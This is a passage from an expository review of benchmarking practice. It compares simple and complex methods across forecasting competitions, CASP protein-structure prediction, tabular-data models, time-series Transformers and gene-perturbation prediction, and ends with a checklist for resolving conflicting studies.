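The winners' leads are a little exaggerated because organisers pick the winner by the same score that they report. But in M4 the noise averages out over 100,000 series, and a 9% lead is far too large to be luck. M5 is less clear because every forecast covered the same 28 days, so an unusual month would have affected thousands of series at once. The winner's lead was also much smaller, about 3%, for individual products in individual shops, the level at which shops order stock.

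In M4, the six entries that relied purely on machine learning all lost to the benchmark, and only one of them beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Two years later, in M5, boosted trees took most of the top places. One important difference was that M5 teams could train a single model on thousands of related series, along with prices and holidays, whereas a separate model for each series has only a short history to learn from. The M4 winner also trained part of its model on many series. The M4 results therefore don't support a general conclusion for or against complex forecasting methods.

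### CASP

The clearest win for a sophisticated method in a blind contest came in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for decades biologists could determine that shape only by slow experiments. For each contest, experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just worked out but not published. Entrants predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

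In 2020, DeepMind entered CASP with a neural network system called AlphaFold 2. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Critical assessment in the age of AI* that researchers credit CASP with much of the field's progress because it let them identify methods that made a real difference. The paper mentions that an earlier contest had likewise shown a program called Rosetta to be far ahead at predicting the shapes of proteins that had no known relative to copy.

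Most of the biases in method papers could not have produced this result. DeepMind did not choose the proteins or the measure, and it could not adapt its method to the answers because nobody had published them. The leading laboratories ran their own programs and had every reason to tune them, so weak baselines were much less likely than when a new method's developers run the competing programs themselves.

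CASP therefore shows that a dramatic claim for a complicated new method can be entirely correct. By contrast, claims of thousandfold speed-ups for the fluid solvers did not hold up when someone compared them with a better method.

### What competitions miss

Competition results depend on the teams as much as on their methods. If a group wins with a neural network, the cause may be the network, the group's experience or the hours it spent cleaning the data, and entries usually differ in all of these. Organisers learn which forecast was best but not which part of the approach made it better. An ablation study by the winners can help, but then the test is again run by people with a stake in the result.

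Simple models may also be at a disadvantage. The M5 organisers supplied a small set of standard benchmarks, while thousands of teams worked for months on their own entries. The best of 5,507 attempts can benefit more from both luck and skill than the best of a few. Someone who could tune exponential smoothing very well had little reason to enter, because the prizes went to the entries with the lowest error and the organisers had already entered something similar.

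Strong methods may also be missing from blind competitions. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, so the ranking could not include any newer method the company had developed. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) recommends that organisers publish a table of the methods whose inventors did not take part.

The test data may be unrepresentative or badly matched to the methods. In one contest on sorting cells, several algorithms got perfect scores on two datasets and none did well on a third, so none of the three could separate good methods from bad. Schwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem with protein structures. Before a large programme began to push for novelty, more than 70% of new structures were at least 95% similar in sequence to known ones. AI models are still inaccurate for some protein families with few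 known structures, such as insect smell receptors, and an average score can hide this.

Entrants can also adapt to a hidden test if they can submit repeatedly and see their scores, which Schwartz and colleagues call the leaderboard effect. The DREAM challenges, a series of contests on biological data, limit the number of submissions for this reason. Large pretrained models create a newer difficulty because their developers may not know or disclose whether the training data overlapped with the test. CASP can ask for structures that nobody has published, but organisers who build a test from existing records cannot be as sure that there is no overlap.

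Contests also usually rank methods by accuracy, without counting the money, computing time and expertise they require. A 9% lower error may not justify a system that takes days to train and that nobody in the company can repair, but a reduction of a few percent can be worth a great deal to a retailer that forecasts millions of sales.

### Living benchmarks

Sonrel, Luetge and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability*, examined 62 benchmarks of software for analysing individual cells. Most were neutral, and in more than 60% the authors had no involvement in any of the methods. But 66% tested only the default settings, which probably penalises methods that need tuning. Competitions and published benchmarks cover the methods that exist when they are run, and new methods appear so quickly that the results soon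 become outdated. Rival programs developed at the same time may never be compared.

These benchmarks are harder to update than they should be. Almost all the teams shared their input data, but only 19% shared the output of each method, so adding a new program to most of these benchmarks would mean rerunning all the old ones. Sonrel and colleagues found that only two of the 47 teams that shared code had made it easy to extend. If the author of a new program starts from scratch instead, they can choose the datasets, settings and competitors, as usual.

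Bartoš and colleagues proposed living benchmarks, described earlier for simulated data, to remove this freedom. Whoever adds a test problem also runs every existing method on it, so the stored results grow with new problems as well as new methods. This has some of the advantages of a contest with hidden answers, such as those for physical systems mentioned with fluid equations, but it has no closing date.

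The benchmark may keep inventors from choosing their own test problems, but because the problems are public, inventors can still adapt their methods to them, which they cannot do in CASP. Adding new problems regularly would help, especially if someone other than the inventors designs them.

Organisers of a shared collection must also make choices that could favour simple or sophisticated models. If they average over all conditions, a researcher can give one kind of problem extra weight by contributing a hundred similar examples. If they average over collections instead, someone can shift the ranking by adding several nearly identical collections. When a complicated method crashes on the hardest datasets, leaving those datasets out makes it look better than it is. Substituting a simpler method's result reflects what an analyst would actually do, but no longer measures the complicated method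 alone. Bartoš and colleagues recommend publishing the results under several of these rules.

Someone also has to start the collection, and a single group could bias it. Bartoš and colleagues suggest a journal special issue to which many groups submit methods and tests, or an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design the test together. They leave open how a field should agree to retire an outdated method. Sonrel and colleagues ask who would pay for the computing, which grows with the number of methods multiplied by the number of datasets.

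## Why benchmarks disagree: tabular data, time series and gene perturbation

Even careful benchmarks can contradict each other. Researchers currently disagree about whether neural networks predict better than decision trees on tabular data, whether Transformers forecast time series better than linear models, and whether deep learning can predict how switching off a gene affects a cell. In each case, inventors reported that a complex network outperformed simpler methods, and other researchers then reported that it did worse than a simpler one. Bias in the inventors' papers is one explanation, but the studies may also have used different kinds of data or different measures, tuned their models unequally, or tested models from different years.

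### Each network on the others' datasets

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column a variable, as in the hospital records of the readmission studies. The usual method is boosted trees, available in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Around 2020, several teams introduced neural networks for tables and reported that they beat boosted trees, but each team chose its own test datasets.

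Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, ran XGBoost and four of these networks on 11 datasets, with a 1,000-step tuning search for each. Nine datasets came from the papers that introduced TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net, three from each. None came from the fourth network's paper. The table, calculated from their published errors, shows how often TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net beat XGBoost.

| Network | Datasets from its own paper | Other datasets |
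|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 3 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| NODE | 2 of 3 | 3 of 8 |
| DNF-Net | 1 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

Together, the networks won 67% of the comparisons on datasets from the papers that introduced them and 17% on other datasets. That drop is larger than the one for methylation software, but it rests on few datasets, and some of the leads are tiny. On one of the other datasets, NODE's error was 2.17 and XGBoost's was 2.18.

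An untuned baseline can't explain the networks' remaining wins over XGBoost on datasets from their own papers, because XGBoost got the same search for good settings. Faulty code is also an unlikely reason for their losses on other datasets, since Shwartz-Ziv and Armon reproduced each network's published results on its own data. They suggest that the inventors may have picked datasets that suited their network and may have searched longer for good settings on those datasets. The rerun started from the inventors' settings, so it could have inherited some of the benefit of any longer search.

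Shwartz-Ziv and Armon write in their abstract that XGBoost outperformed the neural networks even on datasets from the papers that introduced those networks. Yet on six of those nine datasets, the network whose paper used the dataset had a lower error than XGBoost. An average of XGBoost and all four networks usually beat any single model, so the networks had learned something the trees had missed.

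### Why trees did better in 2022

A year later, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) published a larger study, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They compared three tree-based models with four networks on 45 datasets and proposed no model of their own. They tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset and recorded the best result so far after each try. The tree-based models were ahead after any number of tries, so a lack of tuning does not explain the networks' worse results, at least within the settings searched.

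They then altered the data to look for the cause. When they smoothed the outcomes in the training data, so that similar cases had similar values, the trees became much less accurate and the networks hardly changed. This suggests that outcomes in real tables often jump between similar cases, and that trees pick up these jumps while networks tend to smooth them over. Adding uninformative columns hurt the plainer networks more than the trees, and removing existing ones narrowed the gap.

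In one test, the researchers rotated the data, replacing every column with a random mixture of all the columns. The information was still there, but no column meant "age" or "weight" any more. The networks then did better than the trees. A tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it benefits when each column means something. The test is good evidence that the kind of data matters, because only the data changed while the models and the tuning procedure stayed the same.

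Grinsztajn and colleagues dropped a dataset if default logistic or linear regression came within 5% of both a network and boosted trees. That makes sense for comparing trees with networks, but it removes the tables on which a linear model would have been good enough. They also capped the training data at 10,000 rows in the main comparison, removed missing values and balanced the classes, which made the data tidier than most real tables.

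*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets without removing the easy ones, and tried up to 30 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. Almost every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on at least one other. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning one good model improved the results more than choosing between trees and networks did. The linear model did worse than boosted trees on average, but the gap was smaller on small datasets. Its average rank among the 19 algorithms was 12.2 overall and 10.2 on the 57 smallest datasets.

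### What changed after 2022

Newer networks such as RealMLP and TabM have done better. RealMLP, which Grinsztajn helped develop, is a plain network with carefully chosen default settings. TabM trains many similar networks at once and averages their predictions.

A tabular foundation model is a large network that developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. To use it on a new problem, a researcher gives it the labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and it makes the predictions without further training. The first well-known one was TabPFN, which McElfresh and colleagues found nearly as accurate as CatBoost even though they gave it at most 3,000 rows per dataset.

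Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that they keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. Many of the others were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction problem or needed a different kind of test. They kept only 12 of the datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had used, and one of the 11 that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had used.

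When Erickson and colleagues tuned each model in the ordinary way, trying 200 settings, CatBoost came first. When they also averaged several tuned versions of the same model, a common technique in prediction contests, TabM came first, followed by LightGBM and RealMLP, and CatBoost was fourth. The datasets and the researchers were the same in both rankings, so whether a tree model or a neural network came first depended on how much computing a user was willing to use. The second version of TabPFN led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it.

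These organisers were not neutral by the standards of Boulesteix and colleagues. Some had developed RealMLP, TabPFN or another competing foundation model, and others maintain the software that ran the benchmark. The inventors of the newer networks supplied the ranges of settings to search, while the ranges for the popular boosted trees came from earlier work and the organisers. This help lets every network perform at its best, but it could also give networks a small advantage.

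Several outside teams have since reached similar conclusions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) focuses on lending, where earlier benchmarks had favoured boosted trees over deep learning. The team compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without any tuning. The gains were largest when there were few loans or few defaults. The team also checked whether the test datasets had been part of the models' pretraining.

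Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, ran 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Some of these researchers had developed a foundation model called HyperFast, but the main ranking leaves it out because it only handles classification. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0, compared with 8.2 for TabM and 9.1 for CatBoost. The differences among the top ten models, which included two boosted tree programs, CatBoost and LightGBM, were not statistically significant.

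This benchmark also helps separate progress from a change of datasets or researchers, because it includes an ordinary neural network of the kind available in 2022. With tuning, that network ranked 10.6, behind CatBoost, as it probably would have in 2022. The newer networks ranked slightly ahead of CatBoost on the same data, so part of the change since 2022 looks like real improvement in the networks.

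Regression did better in this benchmark than its reputation suggests. Elastic net regression had an average rank of 10.9, about the middle of the field, while an untuned ordinary linear model ranked 15.2. Using the untuned model as the simple baseline instead of elastic net would have made the complicated models look much better. Elastic net also took about 0.006 seconds to predict 1,000 cases, compared with 24 seconds for TabICLv2.

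Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built *OmniTabBench* for size rather than careful selection. They collected 3,030 datasets with the help of a language model and ran every model on standard settings. On the 1,815 datasets that TabPFN could handle, boosted trees had the best score on 31.6%, ordinary networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Jiang and colleagues call this a near tie, but they compared the best of three boosted tree programs and the best of four networks with TabPFN alone. If all eight models had been equally good, TabPFN would have won about 12.5% of the time, so 34.5% is a strong result for a single model.

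They also redrew the ranking from random subsets of their collection. With fewer than 50 datasets, the order changed drastically from one draw to the next, and some trees or networks occasionally beat everything else. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon used 11 datasets, and Grinsztajn and colleagues used 45. Two benchmarks of this size can therefore disagree by chance, even if the researchers are neutral and tune every model well.

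### Which tables are still hard

The most informative benchmark of 2026 is BeyondArena, described in *Beyond IID*. Earlier benchmarks mostly split each table at random into training and test rows. BeyondArena also covers problems where a random split is unrealistic. A bank predicts future fraud from past transactions, so its test rows should come from a later period than its training rows. A model for a new hospital should be tested on a hospital that contributed no training data, which requires keeping each hospital's rows together (a grouped split).

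The organisers kept 142 of 1,128 datasets and compared 11 models. Foundation models were clearly the best on half of the datasets and matched the best other model on another 20%. On the remaining 42, tuned trees or ordinary networks clearly beat them.

Most of the 42 datasets had many rows, many columns, a time order or groups, and these properties tend to occur together. Of the datasets with a time order, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. The organisers therefore fitted a regression that predicted the rank of the best foundation model from all these properties at once. Only two were significant, more than 100,000 training rows and grouped splits. Time order no longer mattered once they accounted for size.

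Many of the organisers work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, or helped to develop one of the other models in the test. They had no reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of foundation models, so their finding that these models are weak on large tables is credible. Their finding for small tables would be more suspect if researchers studying lending had not found the same. The tuned models may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because the organisers could test only 25 settings for each.

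The way researchers split the data can also reverse a result. On two grouped datasets, the organisers compared the proper ranking with the one from random splits and found agreement of only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order. Two teams could publish contradictory results from the same file, without any unfair tuning, if one split it at random and the other kept its groups together.

### Linear models and Transformers

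Long-horizon forecasting means predicting hundreds of future values at once, such as next month's electricity use hour by hour. From about 2020, researchers proposed a series of Transformers for this task, each reportedly better than the last. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared them with one-layer linear models, which calculate each future value as a weighted sum of past values. As Ellington and colleagues summarise, the linear models outperformed the Transformers across nine datasets.

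The linear model has a simple design, but it is not small. To predict 720 future values from 336 past ones, it needs 241,920 weights, and it uses the same weights for every series in a dataset.

Zeng and colleagues think that weak baselines created much of the Transformers' original lead. The older models in those comparisons forecast one step, used that forecast as input for the next, and repeated this hundreds of times, so their errors accumulated. The Transformers predicted the whole period at once. A linear model that also did this was more accurate than the Transformers. This suggests that the improvement reported in the Transformer papers came largely from predicting the whole period at once rather than from the Transformer architecture.

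The comparison was not perfectly equal, because the linear models used 336 past values while the Transformers mostly kept the 96 that their inventors had used. But when Zeng and colleagues gave both kinds of model longer histories, the linear models improved and the Transformers generally did not. Repeating the last known value also beat the Transformers on a dataset of exchange rates. Exchange rates are notoriously hard to forecast, so this result is better evidence that flexible models can do badly on noisy data than that simple models can do well.

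Nine datasets are also less evidence than they seem, because four of them record the temperature of electrical transformers at the same two sites in China, two hourly and two every 15 minutes. A model that suits those two transformers gets credit for winning on almost half of the benchmark.

The best-known reply is PatchTST, a Transformer that Nie and colleagues introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2023). It groups neighbouring values into short segments, so it can process a long history with less computation. Like the linear model, it forecasts each series separately with shared weights. To avoid underestimating the older Transformers, Nie and colleagues ran them with six lengths of history and used the best result. PatchTST generally beat the linear model, most clearly on the larger datasets. The paper introduced the method it tested, so it may overstate the lead somewhat, but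 a lead that grows with the amount of data is what we would expect if the more flexible model is really better.

Some replies were less careful about the baseline. The main comparison in *iTransformer* (2024) gave every model 96 past values as input. This put linear models at a disadvantage, since they need a longer history to do well, as Zeng and colleagues had already shown. The KGIN paper made the same mistake when it fixed the embedding size for every recommender model.

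Benchmarks by other researchers suggest that each kind of model does better on some data. In *TFB* (2024), Qiu and colleagues found that linear models did better on series with a rising trend or sudden shifts, and Transformers did better on series with strong seasonality or nonlinear patterns. They also found that some published code left out the last batch of test data when it was incomplete, which changed the scores for reasons unrelated to the models.

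The debate has since shifted to forecasting foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Like their tabular counterparts, they are trained on huge collections of data, and they can forecast a new series without further training. By late 2025, these models held the top places on GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard covering many more domains than the nine datasets. Developers usually run their own models there on public data, so the ranking is less reliable than that of a contest with hidden answers. *Beyond IID* adds that tabular models can also compete at forecasting, though they weren't designed for it.

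The 2023 result is still correct about the Transformers that Zeng and colleagues tested. Those models learned from a few thousand to tens of thousands of time points, while a foundation model has already learned patterns from a great many other series. The M5 sales competition had already shown how much a model can gain by learning from many related series.

### Predicting the effect of silencing a gene

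Biologists can silence a gene in a cell and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. They cannot test every gene in every type of cell, so researchers train models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Some are foundation models pretrained on the gene activity of millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that none of seven deep models outperformed simple linear baselines. One baseline predicts the effect of silencing or activating two genes together by adding up the two separate effects. Another is a linear model fitted to the known experiments. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), broader benchmarks of foundation models have produced similar results.

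Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not invent any of the deep models, so they had no reason to favour them. They may have known the simple models better, though. Two of them, Huber and Anders, helped develop DESeq2, a popular regression-based program for analysing gene activity, and they know regression models far better than most people who build neural networks.

Researchers who build deep models have mostly replied that the comparisons used the wrong measures. Suppose a cell has 5,000 active genes and silencing one changes the activity of 50. A model that predicts no change is right about the other 4,950, so its predicted profile is almost identical to the true one. Researchers therefore often score the predicted changes instead of the whole profile.

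That change does not always help the deep models. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), which scores changes on a large public dataset, a linear baseline beat every version of the deep model. The paper also estimates how much models could still improve. One method predicts the effect of silencing a new gene by copying the effects of known genes that seem similar, and it scored 0.211. Using the true answers to choose the most similar known genes raised the score to 0.592. No real method could choose that well, but the gap suggests that the linear baseline won because every model was poor, not because it had captured most of the predictable signal.

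Deep models have fared better on discrimination measures, which test whether the predicted effect for a gene is closer to that gene's true effect than to the effects of other genes. A model that predicts the average effect for every gene can have a small average error, but it does no better than chance on these measures. In *STRAND* (2026), a linear baseline stayed at the chance level of 5.0 in every cell type, while the new deep model scored 7.11 to 7.23. *STRAND* also tried to strengthen the baseline by widening its input from 7,000 to 524,000 letters of DNA, which made almost no difference.

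The choice of measure should depend on the use. Someone who wants to know which gene to silence to get a particular effect needs a model that can distinguish between genes, while someone who needs the actual activity levels will care more about the average error.

The clearest example of both is *OCCAM* (2026), which tests a new deep model with four measures in three settings. The model came first in 8 of the 12 comparisons with four other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when four simple baselines were included. If all nine methods were equally good, each would come first in one or two. The new model was therefore better than most of its rivals, but it would have looked much better in a paper without simple baselines.

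The 5 wins included the best average discrimination score of all nine methods in every setting. But all five trained models did badly on average error in one setting, which used a new type of cell and a different laboratory procedure. Their errors were between 0.142 and 0.200. A baseline that predicts the average activity of untreated cells had an error of 0.014, less than a tenth of the best trained model's error.

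Another reply, from *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), is that adding up the effects of perturbing two genes separately works only if the genes do not interact in a complicated way. That is right, and where genes interact strongly, a flexible model has more room to improve on the sum. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had looked at the pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum, and none of the deep models predicted these interactions better than a baseline that assumed no change. The 2026 paper also reports that its new deep model beats random forests, elastic net and nearest neighbours.

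Linear methods have kept pace with deep models on cells outside the training data, where deep models might also have an advantage because they could apply what they had learned about other cells. *How Far Can Linear Go?* describes COMPASS, a linear method that combines a part specific to each cell type with one that all cells share. On cells outside its training data, it outperformed three deep models, including one designed for predictions across cell types.

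*How Far Can Linear Go?* is itself a paper in favour of a linear framework. Papers in this literature tend to report an advantage for the kind of model they propose, whether deep or linear, and to use measures on which that kind does well. This can happen without any cheating, but it makes it hard to tell from such papers which approach is better. A test with hidden answers would help if the organisers fixed the measure in advance and inventors of both kinds of model took part.

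### Diagnosing a conflict

A reader who finds two studies that disagree can ask the same questions of any pair:

1. **Who ran each study?** If the winner is always the method that the authors proposed, bias is a good first guess. Familiarity counts as well as invention.
2. **Whose datasets were they?** A method that wins on its inventors' data and loses elsewhere either suits a narrow kind of problem or benefited from the choice of data.
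3. **Did every model get a fair chance?** Equal numbers of settings are a start, but a limit that suits one model can handicap another.
4. **Does the gap shrink when neutral people run the comparison?** If it does, the original lead was probably inflated, though outsiders may also have run the method badly.
5. **Does the gap move with the date or the amount of data?** If so, both studies may be right about the models and data they tested.

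The first thing to check is whether the studies answer the same question. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* examines a 2024 paper that introduced Deep Lasso, a neural method for selecting variables, and reported that it outperformed random forests and XGBoost. This seemed to contradict the 2022 study by Grinsztajn and colleagues. The 2024 paper used 12 datasets instead of 45, searched a narrower range of settings for the trees, and left out strong tree programs such as CatBoost, all of which could have favoured the new method. But its trees only selected variables for a neural network, which then made the predictions, whereas the trees in the 2022 study made the predictions themselves. The two results do not conflict, because Deep Lasso could choose variables for a network better than trees do while the network still predicts worse than trees.

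The fourth and fifth questions are hard to separate because neutral studies usually come later than inventors' papers. If a 2026 benchmark disagrees with a 2021 paper, the researchers, the datasets and the models may all have changed. Testing old models alongside new ones helps, as including the ordinary network did in the biomedical benchmark. The table applies the questions to the three disputes.

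| | Tables | Long-horizon forecasts | Silencing genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the studies | Inventors, then outsiders, now a mixture | Inventors and critics, then benchmark teams | Outsiders used to regression, then inventors on both sides |
| Whose datasets | At first each inventor's own, now large shared collections | Nine public ones, four of them from two sites | Public experiments that each team chooses among |
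| Equal tuning | Mostly, since 2021 | Often unequal in the length of history | Varies from paper to paper |
| Gap under neutral testing | Early networks' lead over trees mostly vanished | Early Transformers' lead vanished | Deep models' lead vanished on the first measures |
| Date or data size | Newer networks caught up, and foundation models lead below about 100,000 rows | Newer Transformers gain most on larger datasets | Mixed, and depends heavily on the measure |
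| What bias explains | Most of the early networks' wins, little of the current lead on small tables | Much of the early Transformers' lead, probably less of later ones | Probably much of the early claims, while the current conflict is largely about measures |

Someone choosing a model can use the row on date and data size. A lender with 2,000 past loans has good reason to try a foundation model and should compare it with a penalised regression. A hospital network that wants to predict outcomes at a newly acquired hospital faces a grouped problem, so it should start with tuned boosted trees and test them on hospitals left out of the training data.
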